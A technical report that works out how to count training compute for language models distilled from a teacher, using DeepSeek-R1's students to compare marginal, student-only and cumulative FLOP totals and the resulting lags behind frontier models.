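# Counting a teacher model's compute when measuring how far distilled models lag

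## Training compute, capability lags and distillation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers use it as a rough measure of how advanced a model is. They also use it to estimate how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a product or a programming interface. Training compute is a poor measure for models made by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student's FLOP count excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so an estimate of the lag depends on how much of that compute, if any, the estimator includes.

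DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came with several small students that show the problem. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the student with 7 billion parameters solves 92.8% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, and 74.6% for the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The student does less well on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scores 49.1%, R1 scores 71.5% and GPT-4o scores 49.9%. GPT-4o is also a weak basis for comparison, since it does not work through long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1 does, and it solves 79.2% of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the student solves 55.5%. The student was therefore not at the frontier, but on science questions it roughly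 matched a leading closed model only eight months older, even though its own FLOP count would put it years behind.

### Counting the operations

Few developers publish an exact operation count, so researchers approximate it from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a large public database of AI models, sets out the reasoning. Running the model once over a token, a "forward pass", takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

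C = 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, counted each time the model passes over them. For mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, P is the number of active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute is about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure about 18 times too high.

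Running a finished model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third of the compute needed to train the same model on that token. A teacher is usually much larger than its student, so it can easily use more compute to write a token than the student uses to learn from it.

The formula is approximate, since it omits, for example, the attention operations that grow with the length of the text, but this is rarely the main source of error. Developers of closed models often publish neither P nor D, so Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilization of 30 to 50%. When those figures are missing too, it uses the model's benchmark scores. It labels an estimate "confident" if the 90% confidence bounds are within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" if they are within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if they are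 within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative.

### From a compute ratio to months

A distilled model's lag can be measured in compute or in capability, and the two measures can differ. Compute lag is the time since a frontier lab first trained a closed model with as much compute as the model in question. Capability lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a test or index. The models distilled from R1 have a long compute lag and a much shorter capability lag, at least on the tests where they do well. Capability lag depends heavily on the test. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores nine points above GPT-4o on MATH-500 but sixteen points below it on GPQA Diamond.

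A compute lag follows from a ratio and a growth rate. Suppose frontier training compute multiplies by g every year, and the frontier now has r times the compute of some model. The frontier stood at that model's level t years ago, where gᵗ = r. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

lag in months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, meaning that training compute doubles every 5.2 months. An Epoch AI summary of research findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The table applies the formula across this interval.

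| Frontier compute ÷ model compute (r) | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 13.9 months | 12.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 10 | 19.9 months | 17.2 months | 15.4 months |
| 100 | 39.9 months | 34.3 months | 30.8 months |

Take a round-numbered model of 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly 800 times as much. At g = 5 the small model sits about 50 months behind Grok 4, a little over four years. (The formula assumes that the frontier moved along its trend line the whole way. A lag read off the actual release dates can come out somewhat longer or shorter.)

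Lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so a counting rule that doubles a student's compute shortens its lag by 5.2 months, whatever the student's size. Adding a fixed amount of teacher compute shortens the lag more for students trained with less compute. If the 7-billion-parameter model above were credited with all 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, its total would rise about sixfold and its lag would shrink by nearly 14 months. The same credit would shorten the lag by about a week for a student whose own training used 10²⁶ FLOP.

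Converting a compute ratio into a lag also requires choosing the right growth rate. Epoch AI compared the training compute of leading language models from China and from elsewhere, using data to January 2025, and found that it had grown 2.9× a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8× a year elsewhere. It reported that the Chinese trend would take about two years to reach the level where the other trend already stood. That forecast uses China's growth rate, and two years at 2.9× a year implies a gap of about 8.4×. Compute lag, as defined above, is the time since the non-Chinese trend passed China's current level, so it depends on the non-Chinese growth rate. At 4.8× a year, the same gap is a lag of about 16 months.

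That comparison also depended on guesses about closed models. Epoch AI imputed the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores, and found that adding them did not noticeably change the headline result. The practice is more of a problem for a study of distillation. If the frontier's compute figure comes from its scores, the compute lag is already partly a capability lag, so the difference between the two lags is less meaningful. *Estimation* itself advises leaving such figures out of any analysis that relates benchmarks to compute. Even without imputed figures, the uncertainty is large. An error of 31× in the frontier's figure shifts a lag by about 26 months at g = 5.

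### Three forms of distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the term "distillation" its modern sense in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they trained small networks to reproduce the output probabilities of large ones.

That remains the most direct form. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the one token that actually came next. In distillation the teacher's whole distribution takes the place of that single right answer, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher considers nearly right. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

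loss = −τ² × Σₐ p(a) × ln q(a)

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token a, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The "temperature" τ divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities, and higher values flatten the distributions. (Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1, with no flattening at all.) For a given teacher, the loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The method needs one forward pass of the teacher over the training text, and it needs the full list of probabilities at every position. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that is 30,000 numbers for each token of text. In this basic form the two models must also share a vocabulary, or the sum has no meaning.

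Training on generated text needs only the teacher's answers to a set of prompts, which the student trains on as it would on any other text. DeepSeek trained its R1 students this way, using supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples and no reinforcement learning afterwards. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so the student has the same objective as in probability matching. But the student gets only one sample at each position, not the full distribution. Some writers use "distillation" only for probability matching. Epoch AI, in an essay written jointly with Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter, classes generated text as "synthetic data". The broader usage is more practical for counting compute, because in both cases the student's FLOP count omits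 the compute used to train the teacher.

A student trained on text that the teacher wrote only sees situations that the teacher gets into. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation it was not trained on, and its errors compound. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the student and the teacher give the token the student chose. A token gets a heavy penalty if the student gave it a high probability and the teacher gave it a very low one. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the teacher needs just one forward pass over the finished text, because the student, which is smaller and takes less compute to run, does the writing. But the teacher has to return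 log-probabilities for text that it did not produce.

These requirements largely determine what a developer can do with a closed teacher. If the interface returns only text, the developer can train only on generated text. Probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens would add little because they fall well short of the full distribution, and log-probabilities for the teacher's own answers don't help score the student's. If the provider also hides the intermediate reasoning, the student can learn only from the final answers. With an open-weight teacher, a developer can run the model on its own machines and use any of the three methods. The teacher's parameter count is also public, so outsiders who know how much text it generated or scored can work out how much compute that took, whereas they have to guess for a closed teacher.

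### The four items

Four quantities of compute go into a distilled model, and every way of counting its compute is a choice among them.

| Item | What it covers | Approximate size in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| B, base-model training | Pretraining of the model from which the student starts | 6 × student parameters × pretraining tokens |
| F, student fine-tuning | Training the student on the teacher's outputs | 6 × student parameters × fine-tuning tokens |
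| G, generation | The teacher's forward passes to write text, give probabilities or score the student | 2 × teacher parameters × tokens written or read |
| T, teacher training | Training the teacher itself | 6 × teacher parameters × teacher's training tokens, plus any reinforcement learning |

For mixture-of-experts models, "parameters" again means active parameters. When the student generates text for the teacher to score, F includes that generation, at another 2 FLOP per student parameter per token. When a student starts from random weights and learns from the teacher throughout, as in the experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, B is zero and F covers all of the student's training. If the developer keeps only correct answers, G can cover many more tokens than F, because the teacher also generated the wrong ones. The joint essay by Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives lists only three sources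 of compute, since it treats the student's training as one. Splitting that training into B and F matters for students like those distilled from R1, whose base models came from Alibaba and Meta and existed before DeepSeek started.

G is not always small compared with F. Thinking Machines Lab compared two ways of raising an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 60% to 70%: having a teacher score the student's text, and training the student on more teacher-written text. It extrapolated the compute for the second method from a smaller run. The second method would need about 9 times as many FLOP as the first if the teacher-written text already existed, and about 30 times as many if the teacher had to generate it. The difference comes entirely from G, which would be 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for training the student on the text.

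Counting the teacher's compute can reverse the conclusion about whether distillation beats ordinary pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues compared the two at equal compute, training students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation does better up to a compute level that rises with the size of the student. If the teacher has to be trained first, and for only one student, ordinary pretraining is the better use of compute.

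## What a student gains from its teacher

The 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 solves 55.5% of the 2024 AIME, but its teacher accounts for only part of that score. The base model already had some mathematical ability, and further training without any teacher would have added more. Inherited capability is what remains after subtracting both:

inherited capability = score after training with the teacher − score after equal further training without the teacher

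Both scores come from models trained from the same base model, and the result varies by test. Measuring the second score requires an experiment in which another training method replaces the teacher, so the score depends on that method. The usual choice is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. A poor RL recipe lowers the second score and makes the teacher look more valuable than it is.

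Counterfactual compute is the FLOP the student would have needed to reach the same score without the teacher. If no amount of RL on the student's base model would reach that score, it includes the FLOP needed to pretrain a better one.

The compute that the teacher used is a separate quantity. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the post-training of R1 and its precursor, R1-Zero, at 147,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, on top of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. That figure would be the same if the students had learned nothing. If DeepSeek had wasted half of those hours, the waste would not have increased its students' inherited capability or counterfactual compute.

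### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. It fine-tuned one for two or three passes over the 800,000 samples from R1. It trained the other with RL on maths, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

Alibaba's Qwen team describes a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter model in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team took two copies of a checkpoint it had already fine-tuned on teacher-written text. It trained one with RL and the other with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scored the student's own answers. The comparison used only maths and coding questions.

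| Test (% solved) | 32B, RL | 32B, distilled | 8B, starting checkpoint | 8B, RL | 8B, on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPU hours | – | – | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

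The distilled 32B copy leads the RL copy by 25.6 points on the 2024 AIME and by 2.7 on MATH-500, where both score near the maximum. The RL copy probably had the larger training budget, since it trained on more than 5.1 million of its own answers, while the distilled copy trained on at most 2.4 million, counting repeats. Unless the RL copy's answers were much shorter, equal budgets would have widened the distilled copy's lead.

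The lead depends on DeepSeek's RL recipe. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a copy of the same base model trained with a newer RL recipe, DAPO, beat a distilled copy on maths tests. The Qwen team's QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model of the same size released two months after R1, scores 79.5% on the 2024 AIME, though that comparison is not controlled because QwQ-32B may also have learned from other models' outputs. DeepSeek concluded that RL on small models takes enormous compute and may never match distillation, but the second claim now looks doubtful at 32 billion parameters.

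The claim that distillation improves a model more than direct RL does has more support for smaller models. DeepSeek's early RL runs on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful gain on the AIME. A run on Qwen2-Math-7B did better, reaching 22.3%, but this was far below the 55.5% scored by R1's 7-billion-parameter student. That student did have a newer base model.

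The Qwen team's test is more useful for measuring compute because it gives GPU hours. RL took 17,920 GPU hours, about 10 times the 1,800 used for distillation, and still finished 6.8 points lower on the 2024 AIME. With equal hours, the RL copy would presumably have scored between its starting 55.0% and its final 67.6%, so the distilled copy inherited between 6.8 and 19.4 points of capability from this stage of training.

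The tenfold ratio is a lower bound on this stage's counterfactual compute relative to distillation, because RL never matched distillation's results. If RL had kept improving at the same average rate, it would have needed 13 to 19 times as many hours as distillation to match them, depending on the test. Gains from RL tend to slow down, so the true ratio may be higher. But GPU hours track FLOP only if both runs used similar chips at similar utilization, and the ratio would shrink if the 1,800 hours left out the teacher's scoring. The 1,800-hour figure is at least plausible, because *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) describes runs on the base version of the same 8-billion-parameter model capped at seven days on eight A100 chips, or 1,344 GPU hours.

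*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that distillation takes much less compute than RL because a teacher's scores give the student information about every token, while RL gives it a single reward for a whole answer, however long.

A tenfold difference in a model's total compute would shift its lag by about 17 months, but the tenfold ratio here applies only to the last stage of training. If each GPU sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak, the RL run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if RL took 19 times as many GPU hours as distillation, using it instead of the teacher would add less than 3% to the student's total compute and shorten its compute lag by less than a week.

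That calculation assumes that RL could eventually have matched the teacher. It also leaves out the earlier fine-tuning on teacher-written text, which both copies had. If RL could not have matched the teacher, the developer would have needed more pretraining, which improves reasoning far less per FLOP. For example, Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives guess in a joint essay that o1's extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would hardly have changed GPT-4o's scores. The compute needed without a teacher can therefore be many times larger if the developer relies on pretraining instead of RL.

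### Transfer or elicitation

Researchers disagree about why distillation improves a student model. Some attribute the gains to transfer, meaning that the teacher's outputs add an ability the base model lacked. Others attribute them to elicitation, meaning that the base model could already reason its way to the right answer but rarely did, and the teacher's examples make it do so reliably.

In 2023 the evidence suggested that students gained little real ability from their teachers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate closed ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style and how well they followed instructions, but they fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble seeing these weaknesses. The authors concluded that a developer with a strong base model had an advantage imitators could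 not easily copy.

Later work overturned the finding on coding and problem solving. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) used Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to teach the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*. On some datasets the students matched or beat the accuracy the teacher reached without worked examples. But the researchers taught each task separately, and they gave the teacher more elaborate prompts when it wrote the training data. R1's students then made large gains across maths and coding from a single set of samples. By then base models were stronger and teachers wrote out long chains of reasoning, so a comparison with 2023 cannot show how much each change contributed.

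The best evidence for elicitation is that very little data can be enough. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0. It also used "budget forcing", which cuts the model's reasoning short or makes it continue. The student nearly matched its teacher on the 2024 AIME. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the examples would total only 10 million tokens, compared with the trillions in pretraining. So little text seems unlikely to teach competition mathematics to a model that did not already know most of it. However, R1's 32-billion-parameter student, which learned from 800 times as many samples, is stronger, and *s1* leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

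*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that distillation on a small number of examples could beat RL on the same base model. It attributes this to two habits that the student picked up: trying several approaches and keeping track of its own progress. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 11.7% to 30.1% in mathematics over 250 training steps, with two thirds of the gain in the first 50. Such fast learning is consistent with the student inheriting skills from its teacher, but the experiment didn't include a comparison run with no teacher, so it cannot show how much the student inherited.

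A more direct test gives the base model many attempts at each question. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal an ability that the model rarely shows on its first try. If training only elicits existing abilities, the trained model should lose its advantage over the base model as the number of attempts grows.

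Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL-trained models beat their base models when given a single attempt per question but fell behind when given many. With 128 attempts per question on Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed ahead of its base model, which Yue and colleagues took as evidence that distillation can add new reasoning patterns.

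If they are right, RL mostly elicits existing ability, and a distilled student's lead over an RL-trained copy includes whatever the teacher transferred. But the lead could also come from better elicitation. In the same experiments, RL-trained models given one attempt scored far below their base models given 256, so RL had left much of their existing ability unused.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate reasoning patterns from knowledge. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter base model 256 attempts at each of 7,500 maths questions and discarded those it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's correct answers to the rest, so that it would see new ways of reasoning but little new mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared when both had many attempts,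 as happens after RL. R1's student of the same size kept its advantage, solving 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7%, and did no better with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge.

I put less weight on that conclusion than on the measurements. Their own student trained on at most 30,000 answers, while R1's trained on 800,000 from a different teacher, so the two differed in more than knowledge. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 70.0% against 56.7% is a difference of four problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* makes a similar claim from an even smaller difference. After on-policy distillation, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 exam, or one extra problem each year. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*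 (2025) independently supports the claim, reporting a substantial rise in success over many attempts after distillation.

Comparing models by number of attempts can also be unfair when they reason differently. *ReJump* (2025), a study of the structure of models' reasoning, found that distilled students tried more solutions, and more varied ones, within a single answer. Each solution was less likely to succeed than one from the base model, but the full answer was more likely to be right. Giving both models the same number of attempts (k) can therefore give the distilled student more tries and more compute. However, the base model plateaus between 256 and 512 attempts, which suggests that extra tries do not explain the whole gap.

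The results suggest that distilling from about a thousand examples mainly elicits abilities the student already has, and that training on hundreds of thousands also transfers some abilities from the teacher. None of these experiments measures how much of the student's gain comes from each.

### Gains beyond the taught tasks

The mathematical ability a student gains from its teacher is a poor guide to its other abilities. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes scores for R1's 32-billion-parameter student and for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat version of the same base model. The student scores much higher on the 2024 AIME (72.6% to 18.8%), on coding problems (54.5% to 26.4%) and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (69.6% to 26.1%). It scores lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions (72.5% to 79.5%), and on BFCL, a test of using software tools (53.5% to 62.8%).

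These gaps show that the student failed to absorb some of what its teacher could do, since R1 itself scores 83.3% on IFEval. They are not evidence that distillation damaged the student, because Alibaba had trained the chat version separately. The pattern is almost the reverse of 2023, when imitation improved instruction following but problem solving lagged.

Even within mathematics, some of the gain may be narrow. The 2025 AIME appeared after DeepSeek had trained R1 and its students. On that exam the 32-billion-parameter student scores 49.6%, down 23 points from 2024. QwQ-32B drops by 10 points, to 69.5%. R1 drops by about 5, to 75%, although DeepSeek tested it on only 15 of the year's problems. A harder exam would lower every score, but it doesn't clearly explain why the distilled student's score fell the most. The student may have learned from samples that resembled the older problems.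 Whatever the cause, this student looks closer to the frontier when its capability lag is measured on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 exam.

### What each answer means for attribution

If most of the gain is elicitation, the student's ability comes mainly from its base model. An estimator should then credit the student with at most the compute of an equivalent RL run and leave out the teacher's training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that the developers of s1 later replaced its Gemini examples with ones from R1. Counting the teacher's entire training would have given the new version a different total, perhaps by a large margin, even though it was still a small fine-tuning run on the same kind of data. Elicitation would also mean that the base model was closer to the frontier than its scores before distillation suggested.

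If most of the gain is transfer, the student's ability depends on the compute used to train its teacher, and leaving that compute out understates what it takes to build such a model from scratch. A developer that lost access to strong teachers would fall further behind than its own FLOP count suggests. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would still usually be too much, because some of it went toward abilities that the student never acquired, such as R1's instruction following. But counterfactual compute cannot exceed the student's cumulative compute, which includes all of the teacher's training compute, because a developer with the same know-how could always train the teacher itself and then distill it.

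The compute lag of the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter model depends heavily on how much of its teacher's compute is counted. Counting an RL run in place of on-policy distillation shortens the lag by less than a week. The flagship of the same family has 22 billion active parameters and trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding all of that to the student's compute would nearly quadruple its total and shorten its lag by about 10 months.

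## Marginal, student-only and cumulative compute

For each of the DeepSeek-R1 students, the largest defensible compute figure is more than 1,000 times the smallest. The difference comes from which of the four items an estimator adds up: base-model training (B), fine-tuning (F), generation (G) and teacher training (T). Three sums cover most purposes:

marginal compute = F + G

student-only compute = B + F

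cumulative compute = B + F + G + T

Marginal compute is the compute needed to make the student now, when the base model and the teacher already exist. It matters to a developer deciding whether to distill, and to anyone asking how little compute others would need to copy a released model's abilities. Student-only compute is all the compute used to train the student's own weights. An estimator who treats the student like any other model gets this figure, and Epoch AI's database records it. Any later training of the student, such as RL after distillation, counts toward F. Cumulative compute is all the compute developers had to use for the student to exist. A teacher can have teachers of its own, so the count needs a stopping point. For R1's students, the figures below go back only as far as the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 and of the students' base models.

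Marginal compute is usually the smallest of the three, but it exceeds student-only compute whenever G is larger than B. This is always true of a student that starts from random weights, since its B is zero.

Busbridge and colleagues use a similar scheme for such students. In this report's symbols, their compute budget is

compute = F + a × G + b × T

where the weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives marginal compute. Setting both to 1 gives cumulative compute, which they call the worst case. They also consider a = 0 and b = 1, for a developer that has to train the teacher but stores its output probabilities and reuses them so often that the cost of generating them drops out. Since the weights can be fractions, the same expression could charge a student for part of its teacher.

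### Inputs for the R1 students

**Fine-tuning.** *DeepSeek-R1* gives the exact size of the training set as 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Average length ranges from 1,420 tokens for general samples, such as writing and factual questions, to 7,436 for code. At 2.5 passes over the data, midway between DeepSeek's two and three, a student sees 10.8 billion tokens, and F is 6 × 10.8 × 10⁹ × its parameter count. The true figure could be 20% higher or lower.

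Four students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama 3 models. The calculation below assumes 18 trillion pretraining tokens for the Qwen models and 15 trillion for the Llama models, and it uses the rounded sizes in the models' names. As a check on the Llama figure, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts the compute for Llama 3 70B and its later versions at about twice that of DeepSeek-V3, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. B is proportional to the token count, so if the Qwen models had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, B would be a sixth lower for those four students.

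The calculation leaves out the extra training that three of the starting models had received beyond their base versions. The two smallest students started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, and each trillion tokens of that specialized training would add about 6% to B. The 70B student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

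**Generation.** The teacher has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept took at least 2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 4.3 × 10⁹ = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The real figure is higher because DeepSeek also sampled several answers to each prompt and discarded the wrong ones. In addition, Epoch AI points out that V3's attention mechanism is unusually demanding during generation, roughly doubling the compute per token with a few thousand tokens of context.

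The hardware records give a better estimate. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips creating its fine-tuning data. To convert GPU hours to FLOP, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800. They assume that RL, which is mostly text generation, reaches 5 to 20% of that peak. At 10%, 5,000 hours comes to 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is nearly three times the minimum, once the minimum is doubled to account for attention, which would be consistent with a teacher that wrote about three tokens for every one DeepSeek kept.

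**Teacher training.** DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hardware time as 2.664 million H800 hours. From these two figures, Epoch AI calculates that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. That is low, but Epoch AI finds it believable because a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips must send a lot of data between them. The report lists a further 119,000 hours for training the model to handle longer texts, which adds 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP at the same utilization.

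R1's reinforcement learning added much less than outside estimates suggested. Epoch AI put the RL for R1-Zero at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* repeated the figure as about 20% of V3's pretraining, and so did the joint essay by Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives. The calculation multiplied five numbers:

- 8,000 training steps
- 65,536 answers per step (1,024 questions with 64 answers each)
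- 4,000 tokens per answer
- 37 billion active parameters
- 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which allows for the demanding attention mechanism

DeepSeek had not yet published the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI used the figure from DeepSeek's earlier work and named it as the biggest source of uncertainty. R1-Zero actually trained on 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, while Epoch AI had assumed 524 million. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, the estimate falls to 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.2% of V3's pretraining compute.

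The GPU hours give a somewhat higher figure. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 hours, which at 10% of peak is 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.1% of V3's pretraining. Answers longer than 4,000 tokens and lower utilization would each explain part of the difference. An appendix to Denain and Wu's article assumes 1 to 10% utilization for RL. Either way, one fifth is far too high. Even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed, which no real training run comes close to doing, 101,000 hours would give only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 11% of V3's pretraining.

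R1 itself took another 41,000 hours. The total after pretraining is 142,000 hours, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP, including R1-Zero because it generated R1's first training examples. T is therefore about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or close to 4 × 10²⁴ with the older estimate of R1-Zero's RL compute.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reasoning samples used to train DeepSeek's students came from a checkpoint that had been through only the first of R1's two RL stages. This hardly affects the compute, since leaving out all 41,000 of R1's own hours would lower T by less than 1%, but it does affect how to read the students' scores. The checkpoint scored 72.0% on IFEval, the test of instruction following, almost the same as the 32B student. The gap between the student and the finished R1 may therefore come from R1's later training, rather than from the student failing to learn what its teacher could do.

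### The three totals

In the table, G is 1.8 × 10²¹ and T is 3.5 × 10²⁴ for every student. All figures are in FLOP except those in the last column, which are cumulative compute divided by student-only compute.

| Student | Base model | F | Marginal (F + G) | Student-only (B + F) | Cumulative (B + F + G + T) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 22.5 |
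| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 7.6 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 |

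B has no separate column because it equals student-only compute to two significant figures. Fine-tuning adds less than 0.1% to any student's total. Student-only compute therefore reflects almost none of what the students gained from R1.

Counting the teacher multiplies the 1.5B student's total by more than 20, the 7B student's by between 5 and 6, and the 32B student's by 2. The 70B student's total rises by only about half, because its base model took nearly twice as much compute as the teacher. Since F and G are so small, the ratio depends almost entirely on T and B:

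cumulative ÷ student-only ≈ 1 + T ÷ B

T ÷ B is the teacher's active parameters times its training tokens, divided by the student's parameters times its training tokens. R1 uses so few of its parameters for each token that its compute per token is about the same as its 32B student's. A conventional teacher that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same text, and counting that compute would have multiplied the 32B student's total by 18.

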